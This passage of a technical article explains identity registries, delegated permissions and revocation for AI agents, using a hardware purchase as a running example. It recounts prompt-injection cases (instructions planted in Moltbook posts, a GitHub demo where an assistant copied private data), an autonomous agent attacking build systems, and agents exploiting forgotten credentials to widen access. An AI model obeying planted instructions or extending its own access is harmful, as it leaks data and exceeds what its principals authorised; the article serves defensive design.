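| Internal directory | Employees, with an administrator's approval | Owner, purpose and permissions | The company knows about the agent, and a named employee answers for it | Whether the agent works well; anything about outside agents |
| Agent Card on the operator's domain | Whoever controls the web server | None beyond the website certificate | This domain published this description | Which company is behind the domain; whether the description is true |
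| Federated directory | Members, and operators they admit | Varies by member | A member accepted the agent | How carefully that member checked |
| ERC-8004 | Anyone who pays the transaction fee | Almost none | A certain blockchain account controls the entry | Legal identity, abilities and conduct |

An internal directory is the easiest to keep accurate, because the company that runs it can refuse to issue keys to any agent not listed. The most useful field is the named owner, who has to confirm each year that the agent is still needed, respond when it misbehaves, and hand it over when changing jobs. An entry whose owner has left the company is a clear sign that nobody has been doing this. The supplier normally cannot see the directory, so it is of little use to them.

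An operator can publish a card on its own domain without an administrator, and the A2A Project says this reduces discovery to finding the agent's domain. A buyer who doesn't know the domain can search a catalogue that collects cards from many sites. API Evangelist (2026) describes adding such a catalogue to APIs.io, with search by skill, tag and provider. The purchasing agent should use the catalogue only to find the domain, then fetch the card from that domain, because the catalogue's copy may be old or altered. specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* describes a draft standard that would let a domain list all its agents in one file, with ways to verify them.

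In a federated directory, several organisations keep entries under common rules and can look up each other's agents. AGNTCY, an open-source project that Cisco started, provides an identity system for such networks. AGNTCY's *Identity* describes three parts: a unique identifier, data that software uses to look up and verify the identifier, and one or more signed "badges", which are verifiable credentials about the agent. NANDA, which began at MIT, is structured similarly, with a small shared index that points to signed descriptions stored elsewhere.

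AGNTCY requires no central authority and accepts identifiers from several sources. An agent can be identified by an account in a company's login system, such as Okta or Microsoft's Entra ID, by an A2A address, or by a decentralised identifier. An Okta account is better evidence than a decentralised identifier, which anyone can make, because a company's administrator had to create the account. A buyer who treats all AGNTCY identifiers alike should therefore trust them only as much as the weakest kind.

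The designs have not converged. An IETF draft surveying the field lists four schemes based on the domain-name system, as well as Agent Cards and others. Even within A2A, the standard location of the card changed in July 2025, and AGNTCY's documentation still gives the old one. A client that checks only the old location will miss a card published at the new one, so failing to find an agent is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

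### The three registries of ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a standard that defines three registries, for identity, reputation and validation, on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. Singh (2026) reports that people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025. The first entry on Ethereum's main network dates from 29 January 2026, and RNWY's *ERC-8004* reports more than 24,000 entries after a week.

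The identity registry gives each agent a token, a blockchain record that one account owns and can transfer. The token has a number and a link to a file with the agent's name, description and addresses. An agent's full identifier consists of the blockchain, the registry's address on it, and the token's number. All three are needed because each blockchain has its own registry, so agents on different blockchains can both have the number 22.

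QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* warns against confusing the owner with the "agent wallet", the account whose key the running agent uses to sign. Keeping them separate lets a company store the owner's key securely and replace the agent's key if it leaks. The purchasing agent should check the supplier's signatures against the agent wallet. If that field is empty, no key is authorized to sign for the supplier, and the purchasing agent should treat any claimed signature as unverified.

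The registry requires a signature from a new agent wallet before recording it, but does not check the company name or web address in the linked file. In the first draft of *ERC-8004*, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) left users to confirm that a listed domain belonged to the agent, because a blockchain cannot read websites by itself and they did not want the registry to depend on an outside service to read them.

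A buyer can make this check by looking for a particular file on the domain. According to Pinata, a company that stores such files, the file must list the agent's registration, but the check is unnecessary if the agent's description and address are on the same domain. A criminal can exploit this exception by registering a new token and linking it to the real supplier's description. The description and address are then both on supplier.example, although the criminal owns the token. The buyer can detect this by checking whether the description lists the token's number.

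The reputation registry stores ratings, with optional tags and a link to details. Anybody can attach a response to a rating, so a supplier can, for example, show that it refunded an unhappy customer. An earlier version of the standard required the agent to authorise each client before that client could leave a rating, but any account can now submit one. Under either rule, someone can create fake customers to praise their own agent. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) found that a few automated raters had written most of the early ratings.

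The validation registry records checks on an agent's work. The agent's owner names a validator and supplies a link to the inputs and outputs, and the validator submits a score from 0 to 100. The validator might rerun the job, verify a cryptographic proof, or rely on protected hardware. Because the owner chooses the validator, even a score of 100 is only as credible as the validator's reputation. The standard leaves payment and penalties for validators to other systems. Liu found that the registry did not yet contain a meaningful number of entries.

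According to Ethereum's text of the standard, the identity registry cannot guarantee that advertised abilities work or are harmless. The other two registries are supposed to provide evidence of both, so for now most of that evidence has to come from ratings.

### Why a count of agents can mislead

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became popular in January 2026 and claimed 1.5 million registered agents. The security firm Wiz investigated the platform and reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that its database linked these agents to only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. Moltbook did not limit how fast agents could be registered, so a short script could have added millions more. It also had no way to tell whether an "agent" was a language model or a person sending posts through a script.

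If 100 Moltbook agents had recommended the hardware supplier, two owners with the average number of agents could have controlled all of them. A single owner with a script could also have done so, since agents may have been unevenly distributed among owners. The 17,000 figure counts owner accounts, and one person can open several, so the number of people may be lower.

Fortune (2026) quotes Gal Nagli of Wiz as saying that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ratio is good evidence that people ran fleets of bots. It also shows that people could write posts themselves, but not how many they wrote.

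One principal may legitimately have many agents. A large retailer, for example, may run thousands of copies of its purchasing agent, but it is a mistake to count them as thousands of independent opinions. A registry can help by recording a verified principal for each entry, so that a buyer can count principals instead. Limiting registration speed is less effective, because a patient attacker can register many agents over several months.

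### Honest and exaggerated claims in one market

Even when a registry ties each agent to one verified company, the agent's declared abilities may be false, because claiming a skill takes no effort. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) compares this with the used-car market that the economist George Akerlof analysed in 1970. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons") will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars then withdraw from the market, which lowers the average quality and, in turn, the price.

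For agents, suppose a fraction λ of providers are reliable and succeed at a task with probability r_H, while the others succeed with the lower probability r_L. If all of them list the same skill, a buyer can expect a success rate of

ρ = λ·r_H + (1 − λ)·r_L.

With Mittal's illustrative success rates of 0.92 for reliable providers and 0.55 for unreliable ones, and half the providers reliable, the average is 0.735. Buyers treat every provider as if it had this average rate, so a reliable provider could stop paying for a better model and careful testing without buyers treating it any differently. If every reliable provider does this, the success rate falls to 0.55. Better wording doesn't help, because unreliable providers can copy any wording that attracts more business.

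Mittal proves that this is the only stable outcome under the model's assumptions, including the strong assumption that buyers know nothing about a provider except its advertisement. But a hardware buyer may also know the supplier's brand, demand a warranty, or withhold payment until delivery. Used-car markets survive largely because of such arrangements. The argument therefore applies best to small jobs from unknown providers, where a contract would cost more than the job.

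The model also assumes that providers know how reliable they are. This fits poorly with the failure that concerns Mittal most, a fluent and confident answer that is wrong even though nobody meant to deceive. An operator who has never tested his agent may believe everything in its advertisement. Penalties could give him a reason to test it, but they wouldn't make his current claims more accurate.

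Mittal proposes adding evidence to the advertisement. Instead of saying that its agent "summarises contract clauses", a provider would state that the agent gets 91% right on a named test of a given size and date, does worse on long documents, and runs a certain software version. The claim would be valid for 30 days. The evidence matters more than the percentage because anybody can make up a percentage.

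Buyers would also test agents by sending tasks whose answers they already know, or rely on an independent tester's signed result. They would keep records of past results and stop relying on those records after the provider changes the model.

These measures work if faking reliability costs more than it earns. Suppose a reputation for reliability is worth an extra $1,000 a month to a provider. A good provider can pass the tests for $200, while a bad one would have to spend $1,400 to fake them. Only the good provider will take the tests, so buyers can tell the two apart. If faking costs only $900, the bad provider will pay for it too, and buyers will learn nothing from a pass. The tests must also be cheap enough for good providers, who would refuse to spend $1,100 to gain $1,000.

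The only test of the proposal is a computer simulation. Without checks, nearly all providers stopped investing in reliability within a few rounds, and the success rate fell to 0.55. When the extra cost of faking was one and a half times the gain, the success rate was close to 0.92 and about 58% of providers invested. The shift between these outcomes happened where the extra cost equalled the gain, as the mathematics predicts. Mittal says that the simulation involved no language models and that its numbers, all chosen by hand, can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in a real market.

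It is unclear whether anyone can make faking expensive enough to deter fraud in the hardware purchase. A test question can show that the supplier's agent knows its products, but not that the servers will arrive. A small first order is a better test, but a fraudster might deliver a $200 cable to win a $20,000 order.

Independent testers pose a similar problem, because a provider can bribe them. Mittal suggests that testers publish reproducible results and put up a deposit that they lose if a repeat test shows the results were false. This should catch invented results, but Mittal admits that it would not catch a tester who picks only questions that the client's agent can answer.

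### How entries go wrong

A registry entry may be false from the start, out of date, or accurate but about the wrong agent.

**Lookalike names.** In ERC-8004, the agent's name is part of a file that the owner writes, and the registry does not compare it with existing names, so two entries can both be called "Supplier Sales Agent". On the web, a criminal can register a domain that differs from the supplier's by one letter and get a valid certificate for it. Warning signs include a recently created entry for a supposedly old company and a domain that doesn't match the one on earlier invoices. After the first verified purchase, the buyer should save the full identifier and have ordinary code compare every character on later visits, because a language model may well accept "suppIier", with a capital I, as the right name.

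**Abandoned entries.** A company can stop running an agent and forget to remove its entry. ERC-8004 has no way to remove entries at all, according to QuickNode. If the linked file containing an agent's description disappears, QuickNode's directory marks the description as unavailable but still shows the agent and its old ratings in search results. Other entries never had a usable description. Liu could retrieve one for only 72 of the first 10,000 agents. A dead link wastes the buyer's time, but an expired domain is more dangerous because whoever registers it next can publish a new card at the old address, with a valid certificate.

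**Transferred ownership.** An ERC-8004 agent's ratings stay with its token when the token is transferred. QuickNode defends this by arguing that a company may legitimately take over an agent along with its history, but the same rule lets a stranger buy a good record. The registry clears the agent wallet at each transfer, so the new owner must authorise a key before the agent can sign anything. The new owner can also link the token to a different description. A transfer followed by a new wallet and a new link is therefore a reason to verify the agent again from the beginning.

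Liu recorded transfers for 1,816 of the first 10,000 agents within roughly two weeks of launch. Some may have been one operator moving tokens between its own accounts, which the blockchain records the same way as a sale. The sale of a web domain can be even harder to notice, because the card and the address may stay the same.

**A compromised registry.** Wiz could count the owners of Moltbook's agents because the whole database was open to anyone on the internet. It contained every agent's secret token, so an attacker could have posted as any of them. A relying party would have seen nothing wrong, because the tokens were genuine. Outsiders could also edit existing posts, for example to add instructions for the agents that read them. Wiz confirmed that this was still possible after the first repair by editing a live post. Moltbook's maintainer closed the last known hole a little over three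 hours after Wiz first made contact.

Two design choices made this worse. Moltbook stored agents' login secrets, whereas a registry that stores only public keys has no such secrets to leak. Moltbook's posts were also unsigned, so readers could not tell an agent's original words from an intruder's.

### Signed entries and public logs

If the supplier signs its entry, a catalogue or an intruder cannot change the address or the key without invalidating the signature. Bernstein, a program for running agents, signs its Agent Cards and publishes the matching public key on the same site. This protects copies of the card stored elsewhere. It does much less against someone who takes over the site, because they can replace the card, the signature and the key together. A buyer that saved the key on an earlier visit would notice the change, but a first-time buyer would need a key from another source,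 such as a credential issuer.

A signature also doesn't show whether an entry is the latest one, or whether the registry gives different customers different versions. An append-only log can help with both problems. It is a public record that the operator can add to but can't remove anything from without being noticed. The model is Certificate Transparency, which has logged website certificates this way since 2013. Mittal observes that it made misconduct by certificate issuers visible afterwards, but did not make the issuers honest.

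Such a log hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. Changing any old entry would change that final hash, which the operator signs and publishes at regular intervals. To prove that the supplier's entry is in a log of a million entries, the operator sends only about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The purchasing agent combines them with the entry and checks that it gets the published hash. Independent monitors check that each new version of the log still contains the previous one, and compare their copies to make sure everyone sees the same log.

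The log protects against false keys only if someone checks it. If an intruder adds a false key for the supplier on Friday evening, the log will include it, and the purchasing agent may accept it before the supplier notices on Monday. The supplier should therefore have software that monitors the log for its own name and similar ones. For a large payment, the buyer could also refuse any key that has been in the log for less than a few days.

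ERC-8004 uses its blockchain as a log of every link that an agent's owner has set. But a link may lead to an ordinary web page, which the owner can change without leaving a trace on the blockchain. QuickNode recommends storage systems such as IPFS, which derive a file's address from its hash, so a changed file gets a new address.

Once a claim about the agent's skills is signed and logged, the supplier can't later deny having made it, which may help the buyer in a dispute. The claim could still be false, and the buyer still has to find out which prices the supplier has authorised its agent to accept.

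## Tying permissions to an identity and delegating them

A verified credential can show which company an agent represents without showing what the company allows the agent to do, such as sell at the price the agent has quoted. Others can rely on such a permission only if they can check the link, or binding, between it and the agent's identity. Agents often pass parts of a job to other agents, so the binding must also hold after delegation.

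### Three ways to build the binding

Suppose the purchasing agent sends its company's payment service a request to pay the supplier $18,000. The service has authenticated the agent and must now check whether the agent is allowed to make this payment.

The service can keep a list of permissions, with an entry showing, for example, that the holder of a certain public key may pay up to $20,000. If a manager deletes the entry, the agent's next request fails, so the company keeps close control. However, the lists take work to maintain. A company with 50 agents and 40 internal services could need 2,000 entries, and somebody has to add each new agent to the right lists before it can start work.

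If an agent has a signed access token, such as one that lets it pay up to $20,000 until Friday, the payment service doesn't need to keep a list of agents. It needs only the public key of the server that signed the token. However, the token's contents stay fixed until it expires, even if the company changes its mind an hour later. The token should also work only with the agent's secret key.

Finally, the service can send each request to a policy engine, a program that applies written rules to the current facts. A rule might allow the payment if the supplier is on an approved list and the department has at least $18,000 left. This is the most flexible design, but it delays every request, and payments stop if the engine fails.

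| Design | Main cost | A good choice when |
|---|---|---|
| List held by the resource | Somebody has to update every list | A few long-lived agents use one valuable service |
| Signed token | Hard to change after issue; cannot keep a running total | Many services, or other companies, must check the permission |
| Policy at each request | Delay, dependence on the engine, and upkeep of rules and data | The answer depends on facts that change, such as the remaining budget |

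A company can combine these approaches. The purchasing agent could show the supplier a signed token as evidence that it is allowed to buy, while the company's payment service applies a policy before it sends any money.

### From an instruction to a rule

All three designs need permissions that ordinary code can compare with a request, but a manager is more likely to write "buy some servers for the new office, nothing extravagant" in the agent's prompt. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) argues that such instructions are too ambiguous to be the only control, and that prompt injection can override them. In the paper's example of an agent that books flights, a user could put a credit card number and a budget in the prompt, but it is safer to store the card with the booking service and have the service enforce the budget.

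South and colleagues distinguish the tasks an agent may perform from the resources it may use, such as accounts, files and tools. Because tasks are hard to define exactly but resources can usually be listed, they recommend strict, machine-readable rules for resources, supplemented by ordinary language. A language model can draft the rules from the manager's instruction, but the manager should review the draft before it takes effect.

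They leave the reliability of this translation to future work. The translation could easily introduce errors that a busy manager would miss. For example, "up to $20,000" might become a limit on each order instead of on the total.

### Borrowed logins and long-lived keys

Many companies skip all this and let the agent log in as an employee. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as common and as one of several old security mistakes that companies are repeating with agents.

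Suppose Dana, a procurement manager who may approve orders up to $500,000, gives the purchasing agent her password. The payment service authenticates the agent as Dana and applies her limit. The agent's own limit of $20,000 now exists only in its prompt. If it orders $90,000 of equipment, the log will show that Dana placed the order. She can say that the agent did it, but she could say the same about an order she placed herself, and the two would look identical in the log.

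A long-lived API key, a string that a service accepts in place of a login, breaks the binding in a different way, by giving the permission to whoever has the string. NIST points out that such keys usually give broad access and often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. Companies sometimes create a separate "service account" for the agent, which at least distinguishes it from Dana. But Kalyanasundaram objects in the 2026 workshop paper *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* that these accounts have no designated owner or expiry date, so nobody in particular is responsible for what the agent does.

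The problem can arise without anyone sharing a password. If an agent runs on Dana's laptop under her user account, it can open whatever she can. NIST suggests confining such agents to a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and programs they can reach.

The remedy is to give each agent its own identifier, tied to the person or system that operates it. The agent also gets short-lived tokens that work only at the intended service and only with the agent's secret key. NIST says companies can do this with existing standards. It is harder for consumers' agents, because a shop has little control over how a customer's agent identifies itself and may not be able to tell it from the customer. According to the post, people will probably keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy.

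### The fields of a delegation

Once the agent has its own identity, the company can delegate a specific job to it. A useful delegation specifies more than whether the agent may make payments.

| Field | In the hardware purchase | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorises | Dana, on behalf of the buyer | Nobody answers for the order |
| Who acts | The purchasing agent, identified by its public key | Anyone with a copy of the delegation can use it |
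| Task | Buy four servers of a stated model | The agent buys something else |
| Recipient | The supplier and its bank account | A planted instruction redirects the payment |
| Amount | $20,000 in total, including tax and delivery | Extra charges or a second order exceed the budget |
| Time | Until Friday at 17:00 | Somebody uses the permission next month |
| Further delegation | One level, within the company | An unknown agent ends up with the permission |

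"Recipient" can mean either the service that receives the token or the payee. Tokens normally have an "audience" field, which names the service that should accept them, here the payment service. A token with the correct audience may still allow a payment to anybody, so the company has to name the payee separately.

OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for letting one program use part of a person's account on another service, expresses the scope of that access as a list of words, such as "orders" or "payments". This is too crude for delegating permissions to agents. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows structured entries, so a token can include a payee, an amount and a currency. NIST recommends such fine-grained permissions because an agent with broad access may use data or tools that nobody expected it to use.

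### How OAuth token exchange records the user and the agent

A program often has to call a second service for a user who is not there to log in. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define an OAuth procedure for this, called token exchange. It could work like this for the purchase:

1. Dana logs in, and the purchasing agent receives a token that represents her (the subject token).
2. The agent also has a token that represents itself (the actor token).
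3. It sends both to the company's authorisation server, names the payment service as the audience, and requests the scope "pay".
4. The server checks both tokens and the company's policy. Dana's token may include a "may_act" field that names the agent allowed to act for her.
5. If everything is in order, the server signs a new, short-lived token. In one of the standard's examples, it lasts for one minute.

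The main contents of the new token would be:

```
sub:    dana@buyer.example
act:    purchasing-agent@buyer.example
aud:    payments.buyer.example
scope:  pay
exp:    one minute from now
```

The payment service can identify both the agent that is acting and Dana, who authorized it. Jones and colleagues call this delegation, and contrast it with impersonation, in which the new token names only Dana. The actor token is optional, and a program that leaves it out can obtain only an impersonation token, so a company that wants to know which agent placed an order should configure its server to refuse exchanges without an actor token.

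A careless request can also produce a token that is too broad, because every scope applies at every service named. If the agent requests "read" and "pay" for both the catalogue service and the payment service, it gets four permissions, including the right to pay through the catalogue. Requesting two tokens, one for each service, would avoid this.

In a longer chain, where the purchasing agent delegates to a shipping agent, which delegates to a customs agent, the final token can list all three, with the earlier ones nested inside the "act" field. But the standard forbids services to consider the earlier agents when deciding on access. They are listed only for the record, so a service that distrusts the shipping agent cannot refuse the request on that ground. The authorisation server has to apply any such restriction when it issues the token. It may also narrow the permissions at each exchange,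 but the standard does not require this.

This supports Otsuka and colleagues' conclusion that OAuth handles one delegation well but not a chain of them. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that OAuth also lacks common rules for describing the acting agent across its several kinds of token.

### Authenticated delegation with a user's signature

In token exchange, the company's server signs the statement that Dana delegated her authority. South and colleagues propose that the user sign it herself. Their design extends OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, in which an identity provider confirms who a user is. It has three tokens:

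- The user's ID token, which the provider already issues at an ordinary login.
- An agent-ID token, with the agent's identifier and, optionally, its abilities, known limitations and links to other systems.
- A delegation token, which the user signs. It contains the permissions, an expiry time or an address for checking whether it is still valid, and references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes.

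To set this up, Dana logs in to the provider, registers the agent there and signs the delegation. The agent shows the tokens to a service, which verifies them with the provider. The hashes prevent anyone from attaching Dana's delegation to a different agent.

The agent-ID token can also prevent honest mistakes. South and colleagues describe a doctor's agent that can read only text. It logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials, so the portal gives it a patient's full records, including a video from a specialist. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it didn't use all the information. With a token that stated the agent's limitation, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

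Dana's signature would be better evidence in a dispute than the server's, because an administrator of the server could not forge it as long as Dana controls the secret key. But few employees manage their own signing keys, so a company would probably keep them on a central system, whose administrator might be able to sign in her name. The supplier would also have to trust the buyer's identity provider, which brings back the problem of having no common issuer.

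### The intersection rule

A delegate should never be able to do more than the agent that delegated to it. Its permissions are therefore the intersection of all the grants along the chain, meaning only what every grant allows. Diaconu, Yannuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain AuthZ Information sharing for Agents*, extend the rule to agents from different organisations with the formula

E = D ∩ B ∩ G ∩ P.

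Here E is what the delegate may actually do, D is what the delegating agent may pass on, B is what the delegate's own credential allows, G is what the delegating agent granted for this job, and P is the most the receiving organisation will accept. For lists of goods, E contains only the items on every list. For amounts and times, E is the lowest limit and the earliest deadline.

Suppose the purchasing agent sends a sub-agent to buy from the supplier:

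| Source of the limit | Goods | Amount | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: what the purchasing agent may pass on | Servers, storage, cables | $20,000 | Friday |
| B: the sub-agent's own credential | Servers, storage, software | $50,000 | 31 December |
| G: the grant for this job | Servers, storage | $15,000 | Thursday |
| P: the supplier's policy for new customers | Servers, cables | $10,000 | None |
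| E: the result | Servers | $10,000 | Thursday |

Each additional agent in the chain adds another set of permissions to the intersection, so the resulting permissions can shrink but never grow. The rule works only if somebody applies it at each step, or if the final service can see every grant and apply the rule itself.

Including B means the purchasing agent can't lend the sub-agent permission to buy storage, even for a single order, unless the sub-agent's credential already lists storage. The sub-agent's owner then has an incentive to list every permission that anyone might want to lend it, which leads to broad credentials. With OAuth token exchange, the agent borrows some of Dana's permissions and doesn't need matching ones of its own.

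### Two valid grants and one budget

The intersection rule applies to one chain at a time, so it may not prevent overspending across several chains. Suppose the purchasing agent, which has a $20,000 limit, gives one sub-agent $15,000 to buy servers and another $15,000 to buy network equipment. Both grants are valid because each is below $20,000, but the two sub-agents could spend $30,000 together without either exceeding its own limit. Ten sub-agents with the same grant could spend $150,000.

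The company could require the limits to add up to no more than $20,000, for example by giving each sub-agent $10,000. This works with signed tokens alone and needs no communication between the sub-agents. But it is inflexible, because a $12,000 order for servers would fail even if the other sub-agent had spent nothing.

A shared counter avoids this. It starts at $20,000, and each sub-agent must reserve money from it before placing an order. When the first sub-agent reserves $14,000, the counter falls to $6,000, so the second's request for $13,000 fails. The second can then look for a cheaper offer or ask Dana for more money.

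The counter must check the balance and subtract the amount in one atomic step, meaning one that no other request can interrupt. Otherwise both sub-agents may read a balance of $20,000 at the same moment, conclude that they have enough, and go ahead. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that atomically reserves money against both a per-transaction limit and a total limit before issuing a single-use credential for the purchase.

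If a sub-agent crashes after reserving $14,000, the payment service should return the money to the counter, but only after confirming that the payment has failed. Otherwise, another sub-agent can spend the same money while the first payment is still going through.

The counter also has to cover every way of spending. If a sub-agent orders on credit and the supplier invoices a month later, the counter receives no payment request at the time of the order. The buyer could prevent this by telling suppliers in advance that its orders are valid only with a single-use credential from the counter, but a supplier that never received this notice might still accept an order without one.

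### The confused deputy

An agent may stay within its budget and have valid permissions but use those permissions on behalf of the wrong party. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the story of a compiler (a program that translates code) on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user asked it to save output under the name of the billing file in the same directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

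Agents are especially vulnerable because they take requests in ordinary language from many sources. Suppose the supplier's agent offers to beat any competing price and asks what the other quotes were. The purchasing agent has permission to read those quotes because it needs them to compare offers, and it might pass them on in an attempt to be helpful. The supplier would then have confidential information that the buyer's systems would never have given it directly.

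No identity check would stop this, because both the supplier's agent and the purchasing agent are who they claim to be. The purchasing agent also has permission to open the file of quotes, so the file system correctly allows it. The error lies in whose request the purchasing agent is carrying out, and the file system has no information about that.

Kalyanasundaram describes a May 2025 demonstration involving GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. An assistant was connected to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving agents access to tools and data. Researchers posted malicious instructions in a public discussion, and the assistant read them, followed them and copied data out of the user's private projects. The researchers did not need the user's password or the assistant's token, because the assistant used its own access.

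Diaconu and colleagues report a more serious case from early 2026, without naming the companies involved. An autonomous agent spent several days attacking the systems that several technology companies use to build and test software. It ran its own code on a number of those systems and had valid credentials throughout. The attack failed on one target because a code review step detected the planted instructions and did not act on them. Diaconu and colleagues use the case to argue for the proposal in their draft, but they give too little detail to show whether narrower permissions would have stopped the attack.

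The classic defence is to make each request carry the requester's permissions. When the purchasing agent looks something up for the supplier, it would use a token with the supplier's permissions, and the file system would refuse to open the quotes. This works when a program can tell who made each request. But because a language model reads everything as text, often nobody can tell whether the manager's instructions, the quotes or the supplier's messages led to an action. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST considers no single measure sufficient and recommends combining delegation, minimal permissions, a separate policy and access decisions made by ordinary code.

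### What narrow grants can and cannot prevent

Kalyanasundaram argues that minimal, single-purpose tokens would have limited the GitHub attack even though the assistant had read the malicious message. This seems right, because an assistant with a token for the public project alone could not have opened the private ones. It could still have done damage in the public project, for instance by posting whatever the attacker wanted.

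The same applies to the purchase. If the delegation names the payee and the payment service checks the account number against it, a planted instruction cannot send the money elsewhere. According to *Provable Authority*, Google's Agent Payments Protocol goes further and uses a hash to tie a user's signed authorisation to the contents of a particular transaction. If somebody changes the price or the goods after the user has signed, the hash no longer matches.

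A narrow grant does not stop the purchasing agent from making a bad purchase that the grant allows. The agent can also reveal its budget while negotiating, because it needs permission to send messages and no access rule can easily distinguish a harmful sentence from a harmless one.

Permissions that look safe separately can be dangerous together. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. The purchasing agent has all three if it can read competing quotes, read the supplier's messages and reply to them. Removing any one of the three would stop it from leaking the quotes to the supplier. For example, one agent could negotiate without access to the competing quotes, while another compares the quotes and never communicates with suppliers.

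Narrow grants also fail if the agent can find broader ones. NIST warns that an agent pursuing a goal may exploit forgotten credentials to extend its access. A carefully written $20,000 delegation gives little protection if an administrator's key is in a file the agent can read.

Very narrow grants force the agent to stop and ask whenever the job changes slightly, and people who receive too many requests start to approve them without reading. NIST compares this to an attack in which criminals send a victim one login prompt after another until the victim taps "approve". A buyer might do better to let the agent choose among approved suppliers by itself, and require Dana's approval only for a new payee or a price well above the other quotes.

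### When two companies describe permissions differently

The buyer and the supplier have probably named their permissions independently. The buyer's token might include "commit_purchase", which its staff understand as permission to place a one-off order. The nearest permission in the supplier's system might be "order:create", which also covers three-year support contracts. If the supplier treats the two as equivalent, the purchasing agent can sign its company up for a support contract that nobody authorised, and every signature would still be valid.

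Diaconu and colleagues propose that a server should never assume that permissions from another organisation mean the same as its own. Before accepting a credential, it would check that the issuer is on its trust list and translate each permission with an explicit table. For example, a supplier's table might translate "commit_purchase" into "order:create, hardware only, no recurring charges". Any permission missing from the table should give no access.

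Their draft also describes how the supplier could receive the buyer's permissions without registering the purchasing agent in advance. The agent's identifier is a web address, where the supplier's server finds a file with the agent's public keys and a verifiable credential that lists its permissions. The server checks the credential, translates the permissions and applies its own policy. For a chain of agents, each delegation produces a record of who delegated to whom, for what, when and until when. A hash ties each record to the earlier ones. Agents may delegate only if their credentials explicitly allow it.

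The paper compares this design with three alternatives and concludes that only this one meets all six requirements. One alternative copies agents' details between companies in batches. On Microsoft's Azure this happens every 20 to 40 minutes, which is too slow for an agent that exists for ten seconds. But the design's creators chose the requirements and did the scoring themselves. The paper also acknowledges that an attacker who takes over the web address can take over the agent's identity at every company that relies on it.

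A less obvious weakness is how the draft treats unfamiliar fields. It lets companies add their own fields to a credential and advises servers to ignore any they don't recognise. This is harmless if the field grants an extra permission, because the server won't grant it. But if the field contains a restriction, such as "no orders from new suppliers", ignoring it gives the agent more authority than the buyer intended and breaks the intersection rule. To prevent this, agent permissions need something similar to website certificates, where the issuer can mark a field as critical and software must reject the certificate if it doesn't understand that field.

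These rules are still far from being a standard. The IETF has approved RFC 8693, on token exchange, but Diaconu and colleagues say that it assumes either a single organisation or partners with an existing relationship. Their own proposal is an individual draft, which anyone may submit and which the IETF has not endorsed. The August 2026 version expires on 5 February 2027. McGuinness's proposal for describing agents consistently is also an individual draft, dated April 2026, and expires on 1 November 2026. Companies can experiment with both drafts, but a buyer cannot expect an unknown supplier to support either.

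Regular trading partners can write a translation table for permission names into their contract. A buyer dealing with an unknown supplier can avoid most of the vocabulary problem by requesting a signed offer for this one sale, rather than a list of what the supplier's agent may do in general. The supplier would sign the offer with its own key, which the sales agent cannot use by itself. The offer would state the model, quantity, price, delivery date and bank account. The purchasing agent could then compare it with its own delegation line by line, without knowing what the supplier calls its internal permissions.

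## Rechecking permissions and withdrawing them

A delegation that was correct when Dana signed it on Monday can be wrong by Wednesday. Her department may lose part of its budget, so the agent's spending limit should fall. The company may buy its servers elsewhere, which ends the task but leaves the permission in place. Dana may leave, and tokens in her name can keep working after the company closes her account. Or a thief may copy the agent's secret key and gain the agent's permission.

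The signature on the delegation still verifies in all of these cases. As API Evangelist points out, nobody can un-sign data that is already in circulation. Revocation (cancelling a credential or permission before it expires) therefore requires getting newer information to whoever enforces the permission.

### A limit cut during a negotiation

In Reid and colleagues' version of the hardware purchase, a company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 in an online marketplace. Server maintenance stretches the negotiation with a seller's agent over several days. Partway through, the manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's identity and access management system, the software that records who may do what. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal at a price above $10,000.

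The company can't reverse this alone, because the seller may already have allocated stock or hired a subcontractor. It has to use the marketplace's dispute process. Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent seek confirmation before committing, and that the marketplace could add a cooling-off period. They also recommend that both agents exchange a structured statement of the terms before either commits, so that people on each side can review it.

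Confirmation works best when the company's software does it. A busy manager who sees "$18,000, within the authorised limit" may approve the order without remembering that the limit has changed, whereas a program can compare the price with the current limit. A cooling-off period helps only if somebody looks at the order before the period ends.

### Four ways to pass on the change

Suppose the manager cuts the limit at 14:00, and the company's payment service has to find out.

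**Short-lived tokens.** The agent holds a token that lasts five minutes and requests a new one from the company's authorisation server before the old one expires. The server looks up the current limit and signs the new token. If the limit changes just after the agent gets a token at 13:59, the agent can use the old limit until 14:04. The payment service only has to check the expiry time. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, recommends tokens of under an hour over a separate revocation system, and typically gives short-lived sub-agents tokens that last a few minutes. A failure of the authorisation server is safe, but it stops every agent in the company within one token lifetime.

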